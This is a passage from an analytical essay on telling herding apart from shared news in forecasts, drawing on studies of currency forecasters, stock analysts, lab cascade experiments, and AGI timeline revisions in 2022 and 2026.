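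The revision test suggested herding in 86% of cases with the current consensus and 44% with the lagged one (89% and 46% in the detailed results). The error test and the S statistic tended to indicate anti-herding, and Allayioti and Garratt concluded that the apparent herding came from the method, not real convergence.

That is a reasonable reading of the whole, but the lag didn't eliminate the herding result. The 44% figure is far above the few per cent that chance would produce if forecasters were independent and free of noise. Noise can inflate both figures, so they don't set limits on how common herding could be.

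Noise is a plausible explanation here because the forecasts were poor. At the one-month horizon, nearly every forecaster did worse than someone who assumed the exchange rate would stay the same. If private research adds so little, much of the difference between forecasters is probably noise.

Allayioti and Garratt also estimated an average slope across forecasters for each currency. In the revision test with the lagged consensus, these slopes ranged from −0.83 to −0.91, about as steep as with the current consensus. In the error test, they ranged from −0.14 to −0.32. All of them were statistically significant. By the usual labels, the revision test indicates herding and the error test indicates anti-herding in all nine markets.

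The lag may have made so little difference to these averages because the researchers allowed for common shocks with a method by the econometrician Hashem Pesaran, which adds the group's averages for the same month to each regression. The slope then depends mainly on how far each forecaster stood from the rest of the group that month, which brings the current consensus back into the test.

They also tried to control for other reasons to revise, including volatility, economic and political uncertainty, inflation expectations and standard predictors of exchange rates. The results hardly changed. For one-month forecasts, the share of forecasters who seemed to herd relative to the lagged consensus was 44% without these controls and between 44% and 55% with them. Such controls can account for public conditions that affect everyone, but not for an individual forecaster's private mistakes.

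### Why averages drift while individuals overshoot

Delays in reading news can produce false signs of herding even without noise. Suppose a new result justifies moving every forecaster's AGI date from 2050 to 2042, but each quarter only half of those who haven't yet read the result read it. The mean forecast falls to 2046, then 2044, then 2043, although each person revises only once and copies nobody.

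The revision test would suggest herding here. After the first quarter, half the group is at 2042 and half at 2050. In the next quarter, the people at 2042 stay put, while half of those at 2050 move to 2042. Regressing these revisions on each forecast's distance from the current consensus gives a slope of −0.5. But the late readers move past the mean of 2046, which someone merely drawn to the mean would not do, although someone copying the early movers could.

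Average forecasts can also drift when every forecaster pays attention all the time. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) compared errors in average forecasts with earlier revisions to those forecasts. After the average rose, the outcome tended to be higher still, which suggests the average had moved in the right direction but not far enough.

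In the simplest explanation, each forecaster has her own imperfect signal and gives it a weight of G. The errors in the signals cancel out in the average, so the average moves a share G of the way to the truth, leaving a share 1 − G. If G is 0.5, the remaining distance is as large as the revision the group just made. The average is therefore likely to keep moving in the same direction as more signals arrive, even if no forecaster reads another's forecast.

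This kind of noisy information can also distort herding tests, because forecasters never observe the underlying quantity exactly and the old consensus still contains information that each of them lacks. In Clements's version without public signals, the revision test with the lagged consensus has a slope of h − P, where P is the weight that forecasters give a new signal when they can't observe the past exactly. With the earlier values of φ, Q and h, P is about 0.58, so the slope is about −0.08. With the current consensus, it would be −0.58. So noisy information alone needn't produce a large false result if the researcher uses the lagged consensus.

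This result rests on the odd assumption that forecasters ignore the published consensus, even though using it could improve their forecasts. Clements himself doubts that professionals would ignore it. If they did use it, their revisions would move towards the consensus because it is informative, and the test would detect learning that isn't herding in the narrow sense.

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) studied the errors and revisions of individual forecasters as well as the group's, and found that individuals typically overreacted to news while the consensus underreacted. A person who had raised her forecast tended to have raised it too far.

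Individual forecasters can overreact to news even when their average forecast underreacts. Suppose the best weight on each forecaster's private signal is 0.4, but she gives it 0.6. She overreacts because her forecast takes in too much of the signal's error. These errors cancel out in the average forecast, which still underreacts because it has moved only 60% of the way to the truth.

Overreaction also makes the revision test unreliable. A forecaster who reacts too strongly to her own research moves too far from the consensus, and later evidence brings her back toward it. When Allayioti and Garratt pooled currency forecasters, errors at the six-month horizon suggested overreaction in all nine currencies.

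### Do forecasters distort what they publish?

Noise does not explain all of this. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) argues that professional forecasters deliberately publish forecasts that differ from what they believe, because they want to stand out.

In their model, a forecaster wants to keep her error small but also gains from being far from the average forecast, as in a forecasting contest. She therefore gives public evidence too little weight and her private evidence too much. If she wanted to conform, she would do the reverse.

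To test this, Gemmi and Valchev regressed each forecaster's error on her latest revision and on the gap between the lagged consensus and her own previous forecast. They treated the lagged consensus as public information. In their framework, a negative slope on the revision means that forecasters overreact to private information. A positive slope on the gap means that they give public information too little weight relative to private information.

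For forecasts three quarters ahead in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the slope on the gap was positive for all fifteen variables, ranging from 0.44 to 0.93, and the slope on the revision was negative for thirteen. Answers to this survey are anonymous, but Gemmi and Valchev argue that respondents can still have a reason to show off, because they also publish forecasts under their own names and tend to give the survey the same figures.

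They also looked at forecasts by US Federal Reserve staff, which are for internal use and stay unpublished for about five years. These forecasts mostly lacked both biases, with exceptions such as government spending. Professional forecasters also underreacted more to the lagged consensus than to the latest official data, as one would expect if they specifically wanted to differ from their rivals.

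The case is suggestive, but noise could account for much of it. Suppose forecasters share one best estimate, have no private information and don't care about standing out, but each add fresh noise with variance V. If the news that moves their shared estimate has variance M, the slopes in Gemmi and Valchev's regression would be −V/(M + V) on the revision and V/(M + V) on the gap. Forecasts of the GDP price index come close to this pattern of equal and opposite slopes, with −0.68 and 0.81. Unemployment forecasts don't, with 0.11 and 0.44, so this simple kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

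The comparison with the Federal Reserve isn't decisive, because its economists pool and check their work, which may simply make their forecasts less noisy. Adam and colleagues offer another explanation, that forecasters are sincerely overconfident about their private information. Gemmi and Valchev's results are strong evidence that published forecasts lean too far towards private views, but weaker evidence that forecasters do this on purpose.

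If many forecasters do exaggerate, the revision test's usual labels are misleading. Suppose Lena, the analyst whose best estimate is $2.20 when the consensus is $2.00, publishes $2.30 to stand out, and later evidence on average supports her best estimate. Her next forecast falls to about $2.20, and the test counts this move towards the old consensus as a sign of herding. If she had instead published $2.10 to fit in, she would later move up to about $2.20, away from the old consensus, and the test would count that as a sign of anti-herding.

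The revision test can therefore mistake each kind of strategic forecaster for the other. It is better suited to forecasters who first publish their honest views and only later give in to the group. That may happen after a striking AI result, but a researcher would need a reason to believe it did before treating the slope as evidence of herding.

### Checks for a revision test

A revision test should cover many separate events, because in a single joint shift its slope may measure only how much weight people gave to the news. It should also compare each person's forecasts of the same event, because the average can move just because different people answered the survey.

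Researchers should use a consensus that forecasters had seen, ideally with a record of when they saw it, and report how the result changes with a more recent one. If herding appears only when the test uses an average that nobody knew at the time of the earlier forecast, the result is weak evidence of copying. The lag should also depend on how quickly opinion on the subject changes. A three-month-old average may still reflect opinion about next year's growth but be a poor guide to opinion on a currency that has just crashed.

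A slope of zero is the wrong benchmark when forecasts are noisy or people update at different times. A better benchmark is the slope from a simulation of forecasters who see the same news, make similar mistakes and miss as many surveys as the real ones, but never see one another's forecasts. If that slope is −0.54, a slope of −0.55 in the real data is not evidence of herding. Simulations should also include some forecasters who copy others, to check that the test would detect them.

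Researchers can also test whether forecasters revise towards an average they could not have seen, such as one from a private survey that asked the same question. If they revise towards it as strongly as towards the published average, shared news or fading noise is a better explanation than copying.

Once the outcomes are known, a researcher can check whether forecasters moved too far. Suppose that over many quarters, whenever Ravi's forecast is 0.4 points above the last consensus, he lowers it by 0.3 points on average, but the outcome averages only 0.2 points below his original forecast. He was right to come down by 0.2 points, and the extra 0.1 could be herding. In Clements's model, a forecaster who is merely noisy comes down by exactly the right amount on average. Until the outcomes are known, the researcher sees only the 0.3-point fall and can't tell how much of it was justified.

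## What evidence beyond the forecasts can separate copying from shared news?

Members of a group often behave alike. They may influence one another, but they may also face the same circumstances or have similar characteristics. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) uses the term "reflection problem" for the difficulty of telling, from people's behaviour alone, whether their group's average behaviour influences them. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), a lecture, compares the researcher to someone who watches a person and a mirror image move almost together. However long she watches, she can't tell whether one causes the other to move or something else moves both unless she knows something about optics and people.

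Suppose each forecaster revises by the n years that the news alone would justify, plus a share β of her group's average revision. She copies how far others moved, not their dates, so copying can enlarge a shift that news began. The average revision is then

R = n/(1 − β).

If the group moved its forecasts by five years, the news may have justified all five years with no copying, 2.5 years with β at 0.5, or only one year with β at 0.8. Surveying a thousand more forecasters wouldn't show which is right, because the revisions would be the same in all three cases.

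Even a rough outside estimate of how large a shift the news justified would help. If the researcher had good reason to think the result justified a shift of three to five years, β would have to be between 0 and 0.4. Manski recommends reporting a range like this instead of using assumptions that nobody can defend to get a single figure.

Comparing revisions within and between groups can also help separate copying from shared news. Suppose that forecasters who tried the new system themselves moved their forecasts five years further than colleagues who only read about it. In one group 80% tried it, and in another 20% did. If nobody copied, the groups' average revisions should differ by three years. If they differ by six, β is 0.5. This works only if the groups are otherwise alike and colleagues don't tell each other what they learned about the system.

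Manski (1991), in a working-paper version of *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, proved that such comparisons need group membership and direct influences to be moderately related. If everyone in the first group had tried the system and nobody in the second had, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of trying it from the effect of the group. If half of each group had tried it, she would have no contrast between the groups. She also has to know who belongs to whose group, because she can't infer that from behaviour alone. For example, an AGI forecaster may ignore a survey of a hundred people and pay close attention to three friends.

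### Do forecasters with more to lose stay closer to the consensus?

If forecasters copy to protect their careers, those whose jobs are least secure should copy most. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after controlling for accuracy, over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

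The job losses are good evidence that inexperienced analysts had a reason to herd. The forecasts are weaker evidence that they herded, because analysts with less private information should stay closer to the consensus anyway. Jegadeesh and Kim object that the study didn't adequately allow for shared information. They point out that Zitzewitz, who did allow for it, found that less experienced analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus.

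Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified earnings forecasts as bold or herding. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, had been more accurate in the past or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate. These patterns could reflect analysts' fears for their careers, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people with better evidence have more reason to disagree.

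Another of their results is harder to explain that way. Revisions in the herding group were more closely related to the errors that remained, which suggests that these analysts had left out some of their private information. If an analyst raises her forecast by ten cents when her evidence justifies fifteen, earnings will tend to exceed her new forecast. But she may be slow to change her mind, so the result doesn't show that she was afraid of standing alone.

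The pattern can be reversed among economists. Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), the study used *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, by 118 economists and 15 econometric models. Forecasts of output growth were 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus for each extra ten years of experience.

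If older forecasters had disagreed more because they knew more, their forecasts should have become more accurate, but they became less accurate. Most of the change came from eleven people who had founded firms bearing their own names, while those who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont's explanation was that owners gain more from publicity. But eleven people is a small sample, and economists with unusual opinions may be more likely to start their own firms.

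Mitchell and Pearce found something similar in the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel, where independent forecasters seemed to make more radical predictions of interest and exchange rates than those at financial institutions. But *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's analysis on another survey, contradicted his result, and suggested that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain both findings. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, since forecasters can't win publicity with answers nobody can trace to them.

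### Who moves first, and who follows?

*Following the leader* (Cooper, Day and Lewis, 2001) ranked analysts by how promptly they published. *Leaders and Followers among Security Analysts* (Wang, 2006), a master's project that used the same method, explains the calculation. For each of an analyst's forecasts, the researcher counts the days since each of the last few forecasts by others and the days until each of the next few, then adds up each set and divides the first total by the second. If the two forecasts before Lena's came 10 and 20 days earlier, and the next two came 2 and 4 days later, her ratio is 30/6, or 5. A high ratio means that an analyst tends to publish after a quiet period and that others publish soon afterwards, so she counts as a leader.

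Lena may only be reading the news faster than her colleagues. If a company announces bad results on Monday, and she publishes that afternoon while they publish on Wednesday, she will look like a leader even if none of them has seen her forecast. The ratio's statistical test assumes that, once she has published, the others' publication times are independent of one another. That is doubtful when they are all waiting for the same announcement.

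Cooper and colleagues found that leaders' forecasts moved stock prices more than followers' did. This suggests that leaders' forecasts contained new information, since investors would already have reacted to a public announcement. But analysts' revisions were also correlated with recent price movements, so analysts were responding to public information as well. An analyst who follows a leader with real news may simply be learning from her.

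*How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?* (Cohn and Juergens, 2014) tries to measure influence and shared news separately. It uses sets of three forecasts of the same company's earnings. If Lena forecasts $2.00, her colleague Paul then forecasts $2.20, and Lena revises hers to $2.06, she has closed 30% of the gap between their forecasts.

Shared news could have caused this shift if it arrived between Lena's first forecast and Paul's. A longer interval should contain more such news. Cohn and Juergens therefore estimated how much of the gap between forecasts analysts would close if the interval shrank to zero, and treated that as the effect of influence. They used 247,032 sets of forecasts from 1983 to 2009.

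With zero days between the forecasts, analysts closed 21% to 36% of the gap, depending on how the researchers treated cases where the second analyst published again before the first revised. Each extra day added only about half a percentage point. By this measure, influence accounted for at least three quarters of analysts' movement towards one another. When Cohn and Juergens kept only cases where no third analyst had published in between, the figure was 26%.

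That probably overstates the influence, for the same reason that using the current consensus makes a revision test misleading. An interval of zero removes shared news but not Lena's own mistakes. If half of the gap is her error and later information removes 60% of that error, she will close 30% of the gap even if Paul has no influence on her.

Cohn and Juergens do have evidence that analysts also influence one another. Their estimate was highest from 1992 to 2000. Before then, analysts couldn't see one another's forecasts as quickly. Afterwards, a new US rule limited companies' freedom to give information to selected analysts, so analysts had less to learn from one another. An analyst's mistakes would fade whether or not she could see others' forecasts, so the rise in the estimate when forecasts became easier to see points to real influence, unless something else changed at the same time.

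Even if all of it was influence, it wasn't necessarily herding in the narrow sense. If Lena and Paul are equally well informed, she should close at least half of the gap between their forecasts, so an analyst who closes only a third may be paying others too little attention. Inexperienced analysts were no more easily influenced than experienced ones. Being easily influenced didn't predict an analyst's later career, but influential analysts were more likely to be ranked as stars and to move to more prestigious brokerages.

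### How investors react to a lone opinion

Jegadeesh and Kim used investors' reactions to buy, hold and sell recommendations to test whether analysts were herding. If an analyst dislikes standing alone, she will downgrade a stock that her colleagues recommend only when she has strong evidence against it. Investors who understand this should react more to her downgrade than to one that brings her closer to her colleagues. If she enjoys standing alone, they should react less. If she reports her evidence honestly, her distance from the consensus shouldn't affect their reaction.

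The researchers used 49,255 one-step recommendation changes on a five-point scale, from 1993 to 2005. On the day of the change, the stock moved about 2% on average in the direction of the new recommendation. The move was 0.75 percentage points larger for each point the new recommendation went beyond the consensus in that direction. If one analyst upgrades a stock from 3 to 4 when her colleagues' average is 3, and another upgrades from 2 to 3 when the average is 4, the first ends up one point above the consensus and the second ends up one point below it. The first upgrade should therefore raise the price by 1.5 percentage points more.

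Investors seem to have been right to react this way. The extra price movement did not significantly reverse or grow over the next six months, and it should have done one or the other if they had misjudged the analysts. The effect was stronger for downgrades, which fits the idea that analysts particularly dislike being alone in criticising a company.

This is some of the best evidence of herding outside the laboratory, but an analyst who moves towards the consensus may instead be reacting late to news that her colleagues and investors already know. Her change would then hardly affect the price, even if she never looked at anyone else's recommendation. Jegadeesh and Kim excluded changes within three days of an earnings announcement and, in a separate test, those within five days of another analyst's change. The results were similar, which rules out a delay of a few days as the explanation,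 though analysts could still have been reacting to news from a month earlier.

The result need not contradict the evidence that analysts exaggerate their differences when they forecast earnings, because the same analyst could reasonably be bold in forecasts and timid in recommendations. A recommendation has only five possible levels, and there is no date on which everyone learns whether "buy" was correct. An earnings forecast can be any number of cents, and the company soon publishes the actual figure.

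The herding also didn't follow the pattern that theories of reputation would first suggest. Analysts' experience made no difference, and those at large brokerages herded more than those at small ones. Jegadeesh and Kim suggest that this is because analysts at lesser-known firms try to attract attention. Clement and Tse, however, had found analysts at large brokerages more likely to make bold earnings forecasts, so a brokerage's size is a poor guide to herding unless one also knows what its analysts are predicting.

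### What happens when the group changes size?

When two brokerages merge and both have an analyst following the same company, one of the analysts often stops covering it. The company then loses a forecaster for a reason that has little to do with its earnings. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023) used such mergers as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one circumstance much as an experimenter would.

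The test relies on a result from game theory. As the number of forecasters grows, dispersion should fall if they want to be close to one another and rise if they want to be far apart. For example, suppose an analyst's forecast is ten cents away from her colleagues' forecasts, and she wants to be near the group's average, which includes her own. She is five cents from the average if she has one colleague, but 9.5 cents from it if she has nineteen. She therefore has more reason to move her forecast toward the others' in the larger group.

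The study found strong evidence of an incentive to herd. The result held for forecasts made at different lengths of time before the outcome. It was stronger for companies that few analysts initially followed, as expected, because losing one analyst out of three changes a group more than losing one out of thirty.

The design avoids much of the reflection problem because a merger changes the size of the group without directly changing the news about the company. But the analyst who leaves may have been the weaker of the two, and those who stay may work harder or get better access to the company's managers. Any of these could change the dispersion of forecasts.

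An analyst can also have an incentive to herd and still make forecasts that are too far from the consensus. Suppose her private signal deserves a weight of 20%, but she is so confident in it that she would give it 50%, and a wish to fit in lowers that to 40%. Zitzewitz's regression would show that she exaggerates her private information by a factor of two. The merger test could still correctly detect the group's influence, because it measures how her forecast depends on other people, not whether it is too bold overall.

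### Estimating how often traders ignore what they know

Another approach is to build a complete model of what people know and fit it to their behaviour. *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2014) does this for traders of a single stock.

On some days in their model, an event changes what the stock is worth. Some traders know that it has happened and have imperfect private signals about whether the news is good or bad. The dealer doesn't know whether anything has happened, so he raises the price only cautiously after a run of purchases. An informed trader draws a stronger conclusion from the same purchases. She may decide the stock is underpriced and buy it, even though her own signal is bad.

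Cipriani and Guarino estimated the model from 1995 trades in Ashland, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. On days with news, an average of 2% of informed traders herded by buying and 4% by selling. Herding was usually low, but more than a tenth of informed traders herded by buying on 7% of those days and by selling on 11%. On average, herding distorted the price by about 4% of the stock's expected value.

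The averages are low, but herding was concentrated on certain days, so a study that looked only at the average could miss it. Cipriani and Guarino used a model to infer from the order of purchases and sales that some traders bought despite bad signals, without observing any such trader directly. If the model's assumptions about what traders knew are wrong, the estimates of how many ignored it will be wrong too. The model also treats these traders as rational, so they have good reasons to set aside their private evidence, as people in a cascade do.

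### Controlling what people can see

An experimenter can avoid much of this guesswork by controlling what each participant sees. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions on topics such as Swiss geography and crime. The students worked in groups of twelve and estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest.

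When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together. The students became more confident, but the group's average hardly improved. No news about Swiss crime arrived between rounds, so the estimates must have converged because the students saw one another's answers.

The experiment proves that the students were influenced, but not that they were wrong to be. The average squared error of individual estimates equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. So if the variance falls while the mean stays the same, individual estimates become more accurate on average. Da and Huang found a similar benefit to individuals on Estimize.

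To show that people followed others too much, a researcher also has to know how good those people's private evidence was. In laboratory studies of cascades, researchers supply that evidence themselves, so they know how good it is. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, filled two urns with different mixtures of balls and secretly chose one. Each participant saw a single ball drawn from it, heard the earlier guesses, and then guessed aloud which urn had been chosen. When the earlier guesses gave people good reason to ignore their own ball, they usually did, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where theory predicted them.

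Later experiments suggested that people are, if anything, too reluctant to follow others. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) summarises them as showing that cascades eventually emerge, but that people join only when they have a strong financial reason to. However, these experiments mostly gave everyone equally good evidence, so they couldn't show how someone with better evidence responds to a crowd.

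In an experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer, seven people guessed in public, one after another, which of two possibilities was true. Each had a private signal that was right two thirds of the time. Other people watched and made their own guesses in private, and some of them had signals that were right about 86% of the time.

These well-informed watchers should always have trusted their own signals. Because the public guessers copied one another, even a long run of identical guesses contained no more information than two of their private signals. Two such signals, each right two thirds of the time, give odds of 4 to 1, while the watcher's own signal gave 6 to 1. Yet the average watcher followed the crowd once the public guesses against her signal outnumbered those for it by at least four. The watchers would have earned more if they had never seen anyone else's guesses.

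This is herding in the narrow sense, and it can't be spurious, because the experimenters knew what each person had seen and how informative it was. The watchers' guesses were private, so they had no reputation to protect and herded because they misjudged the evidence.

Three further experiments tested possible causes. In one, the watchers saw other people's signals directly instead of having to infer them from guesses. They still gave in to the majority too easily, so part of their mistake was in how they combined evidence. When they saw guesses by computers programmed to be perfectly rational, they herded even more, because they also read too much into each guess. When the guesses came from people again, the watchers herded less, apparently because they weren't sure the others had guessed sensibly.

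March and Ziegelmeyer also describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015), which found strong evidence that people fail to allow for repetition in what others do, as Ines did when she counted Mira's forecast twice.

Laboratory experiments show that intelligent people can herd without any pressure to conform, but they don't show how often AGI forecasters herd. Participants in the experiments choose between two answers and can't explain their reasoning, whereas a forecaster can publish any date and her readers can check her argument.

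The experiments also show how much people differ. Watchers with weak signals tended to trust themselves too much. In the last experiment, March and Ziegelmeyer classed 34% of watchers as conformists, who followed others too readily, and 49% as dissenters, who gave their own signals too much weight. A test that measured only the group's average tendency could indicate anti-herding even though about a third of its members herded.

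## Why did AGI forecasters revise together in 2022 and 2026?

No laboratory experiment has controlled what AGI forecasters could see, but many of them write publicly about why they changed their dates, and some admit that they partly followed other people. These accounts may be incomplete, because people don't always know what influenced them. Still, they show what evidence each forecaster remembers using, which a list of dates doesn't.

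### Metaculus in spring 2022

The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into community forecasts, including one for when a "weakly general" AI system will become publicly known. To count, a single system must do four specified tasks, which together fall well short of automating all human work. In spring 2022, the community's date moved from 2042 to 2036. That April, Google presented PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In May, DeepMind presented Gato, a single system that could play video games, caption images and hold a conversation.

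One forecaster had predicted 2034 when the community predicted 2042, then moved to 2026 in response to the news about Gato. This person had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, because the combination might never excite researchers. Gato did both, which removed a reason for delay that had more to do with researchers' interests than with what AI could do. The same news therefore needn't have moved a forecast of AGI in the broad sense nearly as far.

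The same forecaster also admitted to deferring somewhat to the community, but that probably explains little of the move. If the community's date had a quarter of the weight in the forecast, its six-year fall would account for only a year and a half of the eight years. With the same weight, the earlier forecast of 2034 would have combined the community's 2042 with a private view of about 2031, so deference would have made that forecast later. A revision test that used 2042 as the lagged consensus would count the move from 2034 to 2026 as anti-herding.

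It is harder to say what happened to everyone else, because the number of forecasters on the question grew from 284 to 354 in about a month. Suppose the original 284 all kept their forecasts and all 70 newcomers chose 2036 or earlier. The median would still fall from 2042 to 2036 if 38% of the original group had already been at 2036 or earlier. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so fewer newcomers could have had the same effect. It's unlikely that every newcomer chose such an early date, but newcomers could easily account for part of the fall. One reader at the time suspected that excitement about the papers had drawn the newcomers in, but couldn't tell whether their forecasts came from careful thought or from following the crowd.

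It is also unclear whether forecasts began to shift only after the releases of PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato. In a discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), one reader plotted the history of Metaculus's harder question, about AGI proper. The predicted date had drifted later through 2021 and then dropped steeply. Another reader thought the turn came in December 2021, months before those releases. A third replied that the data were too noisy to identify the month.

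The readers also disagreed about the shape of the fall. A straight line through the whole series fell by 5.5 years per calendar year, which would have put AGI in October 2025. A line through the forecasts from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per calendar year and put AGI on 31 October 2023. The third reader saw one steep drop in early 2022 with little change afterwards. The plot was compatible with a single drop, which would fit shared news that most people read at once, and with a long slide, which could also come from slow readers or from people following one another.

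Shared news explains the Gato forecaster's revision well, but the community's shift to an earlier date is weak evidence about how any other individual forecaster behaved.

### How many people had their own view?

Some people in the same circles were already worried about copying. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022, suggested that everyone might be treating each other's dates as independent when all the knowledge behind them came from the same ten or so people. They would then be overconfident, and groups of friends would converge for no good reason.

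If a hundred people each repeat one of ten independent and equally accurate forecasts, with ten people repeating each, their average is as accurate as the average of ten independent forecasts. If forty of them repeat the same forecast and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, their average is only as accurate as the average of five.

A survey that same month asked users of two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The 91 respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had built a well-known forecasting model, at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed the results.

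The survey shows that some respondents deferred to others, and that much of this deference went to a handful of people. It can't show how common deference was, because respondents chose to take part and people with their own views may have been keener to do so. Some respondents may also have exaggerated their independence because they were proud of it. The survey also had no question about how much weight respondents gave each choice, so a person who named Cotra first might have adopted her date outright or moved their own by six months.

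Some respondents may also have deferred to others without noticing. One commenter on the post argued that people who hear a technical argument for an early date often think they are responding to the argument when they are responding to the speaker's confidence. The speaker may also leave out the best points against the argument.

Another commenter had tried to trace a belief to its source. In 2018 more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach some milestone, but most could say only that clever people they trusted thought so. Those clever people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions were therefore worth about as much as his alone, though his was a good one to follow, since AI reached the milestone about a year later. Following a leader can produce the same revisions as news, so someone who saw only a dozen people moving their dates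 couldn't have known whether they had read a result or listened to Hassabis.

### Two forecasters with one model

Forecasters gave much fuller accounts of their revisions in 2026. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI progress. They forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

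Kokotajlo and Lifland shared much of their evidence. Both used their group's model of AI progress, and both added the same new data from METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Both had thought this length was doubling about every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo revised his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would have to manage with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

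By a rough calculation, these changes could account for most of the shift, leaving little to attribute to copying. If ten doublings remained, a doubling time of 4 months instead of 5.5 would bring the date forward by fifteen months, and 4.5 would bring it forward by ten. Requiring one year of work instead of three removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The group's model is more complicated than this.

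The update also mentioned that some researchers at AI companies expected automated research even sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and had repeated their predictions. The AI Futures Project gave this a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at those companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. One of the forecasters confirmed in *q1 2026 timelines update*, a discussion of the post on LessWrong, that their sensitivity to such opinions was low but not zero. That seems reasonable, but it couldn't have caused much of the revision. The company researchers' opinions hadn't changed, so they could have contributed only if the forecasters gave them more weight than before because the researchers had persisted.

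Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were a little over two years apart before they revised and still about two years apart afterwards. If they had been copying each other's dates, we would expect the gap to have closed, though they may still have influenced how far each other moved or which data each thought worth using. When a reader pointed out in August that their forecasts of a more advanced kind of AI weren't converging either, Lifland found it somewhat concerning.

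By then the group had a new method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies and extrapolated from there. Kokotajlo thought that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He assumed that the speed-up minus one, which would have to rise from 1 to 19, was doubling every five months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he chose the longer figure because he was partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

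Rising from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at Kokotajlo's rate and 15 months at the surveys' rate. In this simple version of the method, deferring to others made his date six months later, in a year when most published dates were moving earlier. Deference can therefore reduce a joint shift as well as add to it.

Another forecaster in the April discussion was influenced more mildly. This person first used other people's dates as reference points, placing their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. They corrected this after looking more carefully at their own numbers, which were close to Lifland's on both of the group's main milestones.

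### A change of mood

The revisions toward earlier dates in early 2026 followed a year in which many forecasters had moved toward later ones. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered its estimate of the chance of early automation because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress the researcher had thought quite plausible. In spring 2026, the same researcher's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%, because AI had become much better at very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. The researcher gave specific technical reasons for both changes.

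In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, podcast host Wiblin (2026) reviewed evidence from the first half of the year and came to expect AGI about a year earlier than before. Five developments, including useful AI agents and fast-growing revenue, suggested that AGI would arrive sooner, while AI's continued trouble with messy tasks such as running a café suggested that it would arrive later. Wiblin thought a one-year change was fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely.

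But Wiblin also pointed out that opinion about AI had swung somewhat independently of the technology. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about forty benchmarks, had been rising faster since September 2024, at a roughly steady rate. It kept rising through late 2025, when many people thought progress was disappointing and interviews by Dwarkesh Patel, another podcast host, dominated discussion in the industry. If forecasters were responding only to the pace of progress, it is odd that they turned gloomy and then excited while the pace stayed roughly the same.

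Steady progress can still produce sudden news. An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will finish about 90% of the time. A small improvement can therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one, and tens of thousands of programmers discovered the difference for themselves in December 2025. Many of them must have changed their minds because of what they saw, while others no doubt heard about it from them.

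### A panel that mostly stayed put

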